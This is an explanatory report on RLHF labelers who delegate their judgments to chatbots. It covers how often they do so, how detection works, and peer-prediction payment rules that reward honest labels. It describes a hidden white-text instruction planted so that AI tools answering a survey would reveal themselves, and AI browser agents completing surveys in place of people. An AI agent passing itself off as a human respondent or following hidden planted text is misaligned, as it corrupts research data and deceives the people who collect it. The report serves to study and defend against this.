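# Eliciting honest human feedback when labelers may delegate to language models

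## Paid human feedback and the labeler who hands it to a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where no program can check an answer, for instance when a user asks for a clear explanation or an engaging story. Much of the feedback comes from people paid to give it, called *labelers*. The laboratory, company or researcher who pays them is the *requester*. Some labelers pass the work to a chatbot and submit its judgments to the requester as their own.

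Human feedback remains in demand even though models can now produce feedback. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) reports that model-written text has largely replaced human-written example answers in training, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI still has people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models.

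### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, a requester collects *preference labels*, each a record of which of two responses a labeler judged better, and uses them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the developer has the language model generate responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to make the high-scoring kinds more likely. Labelers compare responses because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

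Requesters often buy labels from a vendor that recruits and manages the labelers. The two firms agree on detailed instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more labels from the early batches than from the later ones.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published more than 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA bought in this way, along with the instructions to labelers. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied over 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions. Each labeler saw a conversation and two possible next responses from different models. The labeler chose one of six scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no score for a tie, or marked that neither response was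 valid. They also explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. Labelers could look up facts with a search engine but could not use language models. Three to five people labeled each pair independently.

Lambert's example of two poems shows how such a record becomes a training signal. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote regular rhyming couplets, and the other wrote a looser poem about a fish with a three-second memory. Suppose five labelers compare the poems on the HelpSteer3 scale and enter −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. Using their method, Wang and colleagues would keep the three scores that agree most, here −2, −1 and −1, average them and round to the nearest whole number. The result is −1, which means the rhyming poem is slightly better, so it becomes the "chosen" response.

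The reward model gives the chosen response a score $r_c$ and the rejected one a score $r_r$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between the scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen response:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, $-\log P$, over all pairs. If the rhyming poem scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. Had the labelers chosen the other poem, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17, and training would raise the other poem's score relative to the rhyming poem's.

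The formula gives a chatbot's label the same weight in training as a considered human one. The cleaning step before training can even favor the chatbot's label, because removing outliers works well when bad labels are scattered but badly when they coincide. Suppose two of the five labelers had submitted a chatbot's score of 2, while the other three entered −2, −1 and 1. The closest three scores would be 1, 2 and 2, their average would round to 2, and the other poem would win.

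### No answer key, and pay by the piece

A requester can catch a wrong answer to a factual question by looking it up, but can't look up which goldfish poem is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a preference label as one draw from the opinions of a population. If 60% of people would prefer the first response, a careful labeler picks it with probability 0.6, and picking the second is not a mistake. Even where facts matter, the chosen response is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

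Expert review is of limited help in detecting careless labelers. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful labeler from one who guesses on some tasks. For three of four real preference datasets, the number was between 100 and 500, even assuming the expert knew what share of people would prefer each response. A company that could pay for that much inspection could have the experts do the labeling. The company also can't judge a labeler by how the trained model turns out, because training combines labels from many people and often includes machine-generated data. It is therefore paying for care that it cannot see, which economists call moral hazard.

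Piece rates add to the pressure to work fast. According to the Dutch research organisation SOMO, crowdwork platforms pay remote contractors per task, and only if the client approves the work. The news agency AFP (2025) spoke to a labeler in Medellín who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At 10 cents per task, cutting the time spent on each comparison from two minutes to twenty seconds raises a labeler's pay from $3 to $18 an hour. Unpaid time increases the pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South received no pay for about a third of the time they spent on their platform. The need for client approval is the main deterrent to rushing, but a client without an answer key can do little more than check that the work looks right.

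Not all labelers are paid by the piece. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a data page from the job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. An hourly wage removes the direct reward for speed, but a chatbot still saves the labeler effort. Some labelers also work under time pressure, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among their working conditions.

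### Copying, consulting and polishing

*Delegation* means submitting a language model's answer as one's own judgment without telling the requester, and a labeler who does this is a *delegate*. Some labelers do delegate. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs after using AI tools.

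Labelers can delegate to different degrees. A labeler who copies pastes both goldfish poems into a chatbot and enters whichever one it names, so the model's judgment replaces the human's. A labeler who consults reads the poems, asks the chatbot, and decides with its answer in mind, which mixes the two judgments in a proportion that nobody records. A labeler who polishes chooses alone and has the chatbot tidy up the written reason. Polishing doesn't change the preference label, so it is delegation only in a loose sense, but a requester who bans language models outright, as NVIDIA did, bans it too.

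*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum that runs from help with translation or wording, through advice on how to answer, to software agents that read the page and complete a whole study unaided. The paper is about online experiments, but preference labeling has the same range. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, which is also about such experiments, separates help that shapes how a person arrives at a response from help that changes only how the response reads. If a requester trains on the labeler's choice and discards the reason for it, only help with the choice does harm.

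The requester sees only the result. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured chatbot use among survey respondents and counted edited and wholly generated answers together because the recipient can't tell them apart. With preference labels, prose style is also an unreliable sign of who made the choice. A labeler who chose alone may still submit a written reason that reads like a chatbot's, and a labeler who copies a chatbot's choice enters it with a single click, which has no prose style to examine.

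### Why a delegate passes for a careful labeler

The familiar kind of bad labeler clicks at random. Liu and colleagues model a careless answer as a coin flip, and a labeler who answers this way is fairly easy to find with enough data. On two-way choices, they agree with anyone else about half the time and change their answer on about half of repeated tasks. A labeler who delegates to a language model submits answers that depend on the text of the two responses. These answers are mostly sensible, stay largely the same when a task is repeated, and come with a fluent reason. Online researchers used to take careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* declares that rule of thumb unreliable.

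That leaves the pattern of answers across labelers. Two labelers' answers are *correlated* when knowing one helps to predict the other. Careful labelers' answers correlate because both depend on which response is better. Once that is known, one answer may no longer help to predict the other. Among tasks where the first response is better, learning that one careful labeler got it wrong need not change the odds that another did. Statisticians call such answers *independent given the truth*.

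Labelers who delegate to the same chatbot make the same mistakes on the same tasks. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer a *cheap signal* if it takes little effort to get and several labelers can share it. A chatbot's answer qualifies, and so would one from a rule such as "always pick the longer response." In the paper's model, a careful answer and a cheap signal are independent given the truth, but two cheap signals may still be correlated given the truth, for example because the language models behind them learned from similar data.

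The assumption that careful people and chatbots err independently may be wrong. Lambert lists a tendency to favor wordy answers among the known biases of preference data. If a chatbot also favors them, it and a careful labeler will sometimes make the same mistake. The assumption is still a useful starting point because it makes the effect of labelers sharing a chatbot easy to calculate.

### A constructed example

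In each task, a labeler chooses between two responses, A and B. A is right on half of the tasks and B on the other half. "Right" means the answer that most careful people would reach, since no other standard is available. A *careful labeler*, who does the task and reports their own judgment, is right 80% of the time. One popular model is right 70% of the time. Conditional on the right answer, careful labelers err independently of one another and of the model. Every delegate submits that model's answer, so the example covers copying but not consulting.

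With only two possible answers, two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. For two careful labelers the agreement rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

and for a careful labeler and a delegate it is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$$

Two delegates hand in the same answer every time and agree on 100% of tasks. In 1,000 tasks the pairs come out as follows.

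| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful labelers | 640 | 40 | 320 | 68% |
| A careful labeler and a delegate | 560 | 60 | 380 | 62% |
| Two delegates | 700 | 300 | 0 | 100% |

Two people who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of tasks and both be wrong on 90 tasks in 1,000. Two labelers who delegate to the same model, also right 70% of the time, agree on every task and are both wrong on 300 in 1,000. The increase in agreement from 58% to 100% is correlation that the true answers don't explain, since neither labeler is more accurate.

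Real labelers fit these numbers only roughly. Careful labelers disagree more on close calls than on clear ones, and a misleading response can fool several of them at once. Delegates may use different chatbots, and one chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so 100% is an upper limit on how often delegates agree. A delegate's 62% agreement with careful labelers is only six points below careful labelers' agreement with one another, and over 50 shared tasks, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about seven points in either direction.

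## How often labelers use language models

Estimates of the share of online workers who use language models range from zero to more than 80%, largely because researchers recruited from different places and counted different things. Some counted anyone who had a model help with a sentence, while others counted only software that completed a survey with no person involved. Few of the people studied were labelers in the strict sense. Most wrote summaries or answered surveys for small payments, so their behavior is only a rough guide to what labelers do.

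### An early estimate from Mechanical Turk

The figure later papers cite most often is from June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid $1 for a 100-word summary of a medical abstract, which is laborious for a person to write but easy for a chatbot. The instructions asked for high quality and did not mention AI. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

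Off-the-shelf detectors of AI text did badly on this material. GPTZero, for example, caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained a classifier for this task. The human-written training examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The other 320 examples were summaries that ChatGPT produced from the task's instructions. The classifier correctly labeled 99% of the texts held back from training.

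The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) with a cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The published range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of cut-off. The sampling error is larger because there are so few summaries, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

Logs of typing and pasting gave a partly independent check on the classifier. Workers typed five summaries entirely in the answer box, and the classifier flagged none of them. All 15 summaries that it flagged at the stricter cut-off involved pasting. Pasting alone is weak evidence of model use, since workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often phrases from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged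 ten of those. Five typed summaries are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in six.

The study established that some labelers use language models, but it covered only one platform and one task, which was well suited to chatbots. A later paper from the same group, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested ways to discourage model use.

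### The same survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin used an ordinary survey instead of a task chosen to suit a chatbot. In July and August 2025 they asked 250 adults in the United States multiple-choice and written-answer questions about drones and privacy. They recruited on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers, and accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%. They paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey.

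The researchers suspected a respondent of using a model if the respondent copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every written question, or admitted to using AI when asked at the end. They compared five conditions.

| Survey | Platform | Respondents | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
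| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by hand |

The 8% on Prolific is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 19%. Chance can't explain the gap between Prolific and MTurk, but the MTurk figure may be a better measure of accounts than of people. About 41% of the MTurk respondents in the basic survey had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of the MTurk accounts may have belonged to one person or to people working together.

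Asking people not to use AI had an uncertain effect. On a separate page before the survey, Xu and Malkin explained that they wanted the real opinions of real people, and asked respondents to agree to work without AI. The number of respondents suspected of using AI fell from four to none, which could easily be due to chance. They did not test the request on MTurk, where AI use was far more common. The longer survey had one suspected user, so it did not support the idea that tired respondents turn to chatbots, at least within ten minutes.

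Disabling copy and paste on MTurk had a clearer but mixed effect. Because two of the three grounds for suspicion depend on pasting, the researchers had to read every response and its log, so their figure of at least 27.5% is not strictly comparable with the 83.7%. The typing record was missing for 14% of the responses, which suggests that those respondents had switched off the script that blocked pasting. One-word or irrelevant answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, made up 29% of responses, probably because some people who could no longer paste a chatbot's answer wrote junk instead.

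Nobody knows for certain which of the 250 respondents used a model. The rules would miss someone who gave a chatbot screenshots and pasted its answers to only one or two questions, and they could wrongly flag someone who drafted every answer in a word processor. There is some evidence that the rules flagged real chatbot users. Xu and Malkin asked all respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged respondents in the four conditions that allowed pasting, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 respondents chose a scientist or technologist.

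### Asking people, and counting pastes

None of the 150 Prolific respondents in that study admitted to using AI on the survey, but people are more forthcoming about their general habits. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of the research participants surveyed had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school, adds that the sample was about 800 Prolific users. The researchers promised them that admitting to using models would not affect their eligibility for later studies. About a quarter used models sometimes, and fewer than a tenth used them very often.

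This 34% is compatible with Xu and Malkin's 8%, because the first figure counts people who have ever used a model on a survey and the second counts only those who used one on a particular survey. If 34% of Prolific users each used a model on one survey in four, between 8% and 9% would use one on any given survey. People may overreport or underreport their use, though they have more reason to hide it than to invent it. Much of the reported use may also be polishing, since the most common reason respondents gave was needing help to express their thoughts.

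A third way to estimate use is to compare answers from before and after ChatGPT. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) did this for seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in the studies from after 2022. According to Xu and Malkin, the paper estimated that roughly 30% of written answers in the later surveys were AI-generated. The older surveys serve as a control, because any answer from before ChatGPT that a detector flags is almost certainly a false alarm. The estimate still covers only written answers, and it is a share of answers, whereas Zhang, Xu and Alvero counted people.

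The highest figure for Prolific, 45%, is also the least reliable. It is the share of participants whom Rilla and colleagues logged copying or pasting on one page of a pilot study. That share is closer to an upper limit on the rate of model-influenced answers, though they seem to treat it as the rate itself. In the four conditions of Xu and Malkin's study that allowed pasting, 31% of respondents copied or pasted something, but only 23% met the stricter tests for suspicion.

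For their main study, Rilla and colleagues added bot checks and blocked pasting. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The researchers also hid an instruction to use the word "hazelnut" in white text that a program could read but a person would not see, and 1.6% of participants included the word in their answers. The safeguards may have deterred model use or just led participants to hide it. A few participants who passed every check still submitted identical nonsense.

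### What requesters notice

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). A hundred of them had collected free-text answers from online workers, including 38 who did so to train models. Forty-four of the hundred had seen language model use in their own data.

This figure is a share of researchers, so it is a poor guide to the share of answers that involved a model. A researcher who saw one obvious chatbot answer in years of work would be among the 44. Researchers can also miss a great deal of model use. Those with more than five years' experience were more likely to have seen it, at 60%, perhaps because they are better at spotting it or simply because they have collected more data. The sample, recruited through mailing lists, social media and emails to people who had published on crowdsourcing,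 leans towards early-career researchers in language technology. Researchers who had seen model use may have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey, which had no rule against it.

The 44 relied mostly on impressions. Twenty-eight of them judged by a chatbot-like style, and the same number by unusually fast work. Speed may be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users took a median of about ten minutes on the questions, compared with about six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Firmer evidence was rarer. Nine of the 44 heard from workers who said they had used an AI tool. Six of the 44 left the suspect answers in their data and did not treat them differently.

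Commercial laboratories publish no comparable figures. The best account of their contractors is a September report for the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, managers had caught "tons" of them. Another admitted to using it for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

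Some contractors review the work of others, and their instructions show that detecting AI use is uncertain. The instructions forbid GPTZero and similar tools as unreliable. Reviewers are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue," with clues including repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very quick completion. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would help the contractor hide it. Mercor, the company that hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

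The report leaves little doubt that paid feedback workers use models despite a ban, but we can't calculate a rate from it. The sources are anonymous, "tons" is too vague, and the dismissals leave out workers who weren't caught and may include some who did nothing wrong.

Labelers also produce bad labels without using language models. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about picking responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training.

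### Software that answers without a person

The estimates so far concern people who use a chatbot, whereas an *AI agent* completes the whole survey by itself. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on survey fraud confuse the two. They also distinguish an agent that a person gives a survey link to from one that maintains an account on a recruitment platform without human involvement, which is much harder. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

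Two 2026 studies of AI agents in online surveys had very different results. Gordon and colleagues found hardly any agents outside MTurk (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that 6% to 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*).

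| | Gordon and colleagues | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5,200 respondents, ten platforms | Seven platforms |
| What counts as a detection | Failing an automated "environment check" | Failing tests that separate people from AI agents |
| Rate on MTurk | 11–16% | 40% |
| Rate elsewhere | 1% or less | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |
| Known humans wrongly flagged | 0 of 124 | 2.4% |
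| Funding | Prolific | None named in the abstract |

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the platform figures for the second study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) gives the figures for known humans in the first study, and reports that the check also caught all 125 surveys that five AI systems completed for the researchers.

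False alarms account for part of the gap. Suppose the tests in the second study catch every agent and wrongly fail a share $f$ of people. If a share $r$ of all respondents fail, the share $a$ who are agents is

$$a = \frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

With a false-alarm rate $f$ of 2.4%, Prolific's 6% becomes 3.7%, CloudResearch's 10% becomes 7.8%, and MTurk's 40% becomes 38.5%. The correction cuts the Prolific figure by over a third but barely changes the MTurk one. It may be too small, because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues measured false alarms on people they tested in person. A person at home who asks a chatbot about a puzzling question might fail an AI test without being an agent.

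Gordon and colleagues separately counted people who used models to help with their answers. They saw signs of this at rates in line with other recent work, mostly on open-ended or difficult questions. Their low figure therefore isn't evidence that people on these platforms rarely use chatbots. Even the MTurk respondents they flagged looked more like the crude scripted bots of earlier years than like language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch that when the researchers gave the survey to three chatbots as a benchmark, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure, while the flagged respondents did poorly.

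Prolific's involvement is a reason for caution, since the company paid for the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed in 2025 that an agent could complete a survey undetected, declined an invitation to join the project. He objects that nobody outside the company can test the tool. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific, so the company's interest probably doesn't explain the ranking of platforms, but the figure of 1% or less has not been checked independently.

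Both studies will soon be out of date. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of agents in their responses from mid-2025. In February 2026 they instructed three commercial browser agents to take their survey, 90 times each. Google's Gemini never completed it, Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times and Perplexity's agent 28 times. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, Claude completed none of 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed seven. Commercial agents' tendency to refuse may have helped keep the counts low, but it offers no protection against people who build their own agents.

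### Written answers and clicks

Nearly all of these estimates concern written answers, but labelers give a preference by clicking on an option. No published study appears to have measured how often they delegate that choice. Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed a method for detecting model use in multiple-choice labels, but the only evidence they cite that people use models comes from peer reviews and summaries of abstracts, which are both written work.

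The closest evidence comes from a multiple-choice question that Xu and Malkin used to check whether respondents had understood a paragraph. Current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. So did 91% of the respondents not suspected of using a model, but only 67% of the suspects. If the suspects had also given this question to a chatbot, nearly all of them should have been right. Xu and Malkin think that some used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. But the gap may show only that people on MTurk read less carefully, because by the study's percentages, 41 of the 46 suspects were on MTurk and 145 of the other 153 respondents were on Prolific.

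Labelers have more reason than survey respondents to let a chatbot choose an answer for them. Ticking a box in a survey takes a few seconds, less time than consulting a chatbot. Comparing two long responses is difficult and can take minutes, and Gordon and colleagues saw people turn to models on difficult items. Some requesters also want a written reason, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3. A labeler who asks a chatbot to write the reason has to show it both responses, so it can make the choice too. But a contractor on a well-paid project has more to lose than an anonymous survey respondent. There is no good basis for estimating a rate of delegation from these considerations.

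Existing methods would struggle to estimate how often labelers copy a language model's choices, because these methods depend on pasted text, a chatbot's prose style or the labeler's own admission. A labeler who clicks the option a model chose may leave none of this evidence, so the requester then has to compare the labeler's choices with other people's.

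## Paying labelers by how their answers relate to their peers'

A requester that can't check a preference label against a right answer can still compare it with other people's labels. Under *peer prediction*, a labeler's pay depends on how their answers relate statistically to other labelers' answers. The designers of these payment rules claim that, under a suitable rule, a labeler who reads both responses and reports an honest judgment earns at least as much on average as with any other strategy, and more than by answering blindly, provided the other labelers are honest too. The requester doesn't need to know which response is better or have an expert check the work.

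Paying labelers just for agreeing would not have this effect. They could agree on every task without reading anything by always picking the first response, and a labeler with a sincere but unusual opinion would lose money by reporting it.

### An answer as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the first rule of this kind in 2005, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The requester treats each labeler's answer as a forecast of what another labeler will say and pays according to its accuracy. The requester must know how labelers' answers correlate to do this, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016).

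In the constructed example, a careful labeler who prefers A should expect a careful peer to agree with probability 0.68, so the requester treats the answer "A" as a 68% forecast that the peer will also answer A. The requester grades this forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probabilities they believe. One such rule pays one point minus the square of the forecast error, so the answer "A" earns 0.90 points if the peer answers A and 0.54 if the peer answers B. A labeler who prefers A can expect 0.78 points for answering A and 0.65 for answering B.

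Honesty pays more if the peer is honest. But if all labelers answer A without reading, each earns 0.90 every time. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that this flaw is unavoidable with two labelers and a single two-way question. If the requester asks only for answers, some pattern of blind answering always pays more than answering truthfully.

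### Agreement beyond chance

Two labelers who agree on one task may both have read it or both have answered blindly, as Dasgupta and Ghosh pointed out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). A batch of tasks can separate the two cases. Blind answers agree as often across different tasks as on the same task, while careful answers agree more often on the same task because both labelers are looking at the same two responses.

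Shnayder and colleagues generalized this idea in the *correlated agreement* (CA) rule. The requester picks a task that both labelers have done, without telling them which, and gives each a point if their answers to it agree. It then compares one labeler's answer to a second task with the other's answer to a third, and deducts a point if those agree. The average score is

$$\text{CA} = \Pr(\text{agree on the same task}) - \Pr(\text{agree across different tasks})$$

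Two careful labelers in the example agree on 68% of shared tasks. When one labeler's answer to a task is compared with the other's answer to a different task, the two answers are independent and each is A half the time, so they match 50% of the time. The labelers' CA score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

Two labelers who always answer A agree on everything and score 1 − 1 = 0. Random answers also score zero on average. If a labeler answers A with probability $r$ without looking at the task, and the peer answers A on a share $s$ of tasks, they agree with probability $rs + (1-r)(1-s)$ whether or not their answers concern the same task, so the two agreement rates cancel. This holds even if the peer is careful, so a labeler who answers blindly can't benefit from the peer's work. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's words, labelers "obtain positive rewards only when they put effort into their evaluations."

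The requester converts points into money at a rate that covers the labeler's effort. If a careful judgment takes 100 seconds longer than a blind click and a labeler values time at $6 an hour, the extra effort costs 17 cents, so a point has to be worth at least 93 cents. Both answers also have to be common. If A were right on 90% of tasks, the careful pair's score would fall to 0.065, because most of their agreement would be expected by chance. With preference labels, the requester can keep both answers common by showing the two responses in random order.

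### What the guarantee covers

Shnayder and colleagues call CA *informed truthful* because no combination of strategies pays more than everyone answering honestly, and any strategy that ignores the tasks pays strictly less. Honesty is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that no labeler gains by being the only one to depart from it.

Other equilibria exist too. If everyone else answers at random, a careful labeler also earns zero and has no reason to read, though the zero payment makes this equilibrium unattractive. If all labelers entered B when they preferred A and A when they preferred B, they would agree exactly as often as before and earn the full 0.18, but the requester would get every label backwards. Shnayder and colleagues don't consider this a practical worry, since labelers would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it.

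Exact-match scoring is easier to exploit when a scale has more than two answers. On NVIDIA's six-point scale, a labeler who enters 2 should expect more 1s and 3s from peers than usual. Under an exact-match rule, labelers can raise their scores by agreeing to enter 1 whenever they would have chosen 1 or 2. CA removes this incentive by counting any two answers as agreement if they occur together more often than chance predicts. In 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that an exact-match rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

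CA's flexibility requires the requester to know which answers tend to occur together, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains. The requester can learn this from the labels, but the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. At that rate, a six-point scale needs about 27 times as many tasks as a two-way choice.

The guarantee also applies only to average scores, so it is sufficient only for labelers who care about nothing but their average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that requesters often prefer to pay a bonus for scores above some threshold, which can leave honest labelers worse off than dishonest ones. Suppose two labelers do two tasks, each task serves once as the bonus task, and the requester pays a labeler a bonus unless their total score is negative. A labeler who always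 answers A scores exactly zero and is sure of the bonus. A careful labeler in this constructed example scores below zero, and so loses the bonus, about 5% of the time.

One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues had already suggested for people who dislike risk. Anyone who would rather win than lose then wants the highest average score. But the lottery adds luck, so pay follows effort less closely. Zhang and colleagues partly reduce this problem by dividing the tasks into groups and holding a lottery for each.

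For two-way choices they also propose *enforced agreement*, in which the requester fixes how many As and Bs each labeler's batch must contain, flips randomly chosen answers to correct any surplus, and pays for simple agreement with peers. Always answering A no longer helps, because the requester will flip half of those answers. In most of their experiments with two-way choices, scores under this rule responded to effort more clearly than under any other rule that still worked for risk-averse labelers.

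### How many shared tasks the rules need

Yuqing Kong proposed a rule with a stronger guarantee in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). It rests on a quantity called *determinant mutual information* (DMI), and the requester needs no knowledge of how answers correlate. For two-way choices, the requester takes four tasks that both labelers have done and splits them into two pairs. For each pair it counts how often the labelers answered A and A, B and B, A and B, or B and A, and computes the determinant

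$$n_{AA}\,n_{BB} - n_{AB}\,n_{BA}$$

The payment is the product of the two determinants. Blind answers earn zero on average, as under CA. Labelers also can't raise their average payment by distorting honest answers, whatever the peer does, as long as the labeler and the peer each treat every task the same way.

That last condition matters when labelers see a whole batch before answering. In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026), Frongillo shows that honesty remains an equilibrium in this case but may no longer be the best-paid one. Two labelers who both enter A, B, A, B without reading earn 1 each, while two who answer honestly and always see the same thing earn 1/4 each on average. A requester could break this pattern by giving each labeler the tasks in a different random order, which CA's designers already assume.

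Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that when each task has two possible answers, this kind of guarantee requires at least four tasks. With four or five tasks, DMI and its rescaled versions are the only rules that provide it, and other rules become possible at six. If the number of tasks may vary, one rule needs fewer than three on average.

Kong (2026) proved in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that such a rule needs at least $2n$ shared tasks for scales with $n$ answers, and that $2n$ are enough. If one labeler uses a longer scale than the other, every such rule pays that labeler zero on average. Two tasks can be enough for weaker guarantees.

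Ordinary contracts don't give labelers the twelve shared tasks needed for a six-point scale. NVIDIA collected three to five labels on each of 40,000 comparisons from 6,400 labelers, an average of roughly 19 to 31 labels per labeler. If the vendors had assigned tasks at random, two labelers would rarely have had even one in common. A requester who wants to use these rules has to give everyone in a small group the same batch of tasks.

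### Comparisons that share an item

CA and DMI treat tasks as unrelated draws from one pool, but comparisons are often related. A labeler who prefers the first poem to the second and the second to the third will probably prefer the first to the third. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this connection and requires only one comparison from each labeler.

Suppose labeler $i$ compares two goldfish poems, the couplets and the looser poem. The requester finds labeler $j$, who compared a third poem with the looser one, and labeler $k$, who compared the same third poem with the couplets. If $i$ prefers the couplets, that is some evidence that the couplets are strong and the looser poem is weak, so the third poem is more likely to beat the looser poem than to beat the couplets.

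Write each answer $s$ as 1 if the labeler preferred the first-named poem and −1 otherwise. The requester pays $i$

$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

so $i$ gains by agreeing with $j$, the peer expected to agree more, and loses by agreeing with $k$. If $j$ preferred the third poem and $k$ preferred the couplets, $i$ earns 2 for choosing the couplets and −2 for choosing the looser poem. If the third poem won both comparisons or lost both, $i$ earns nothing either way.

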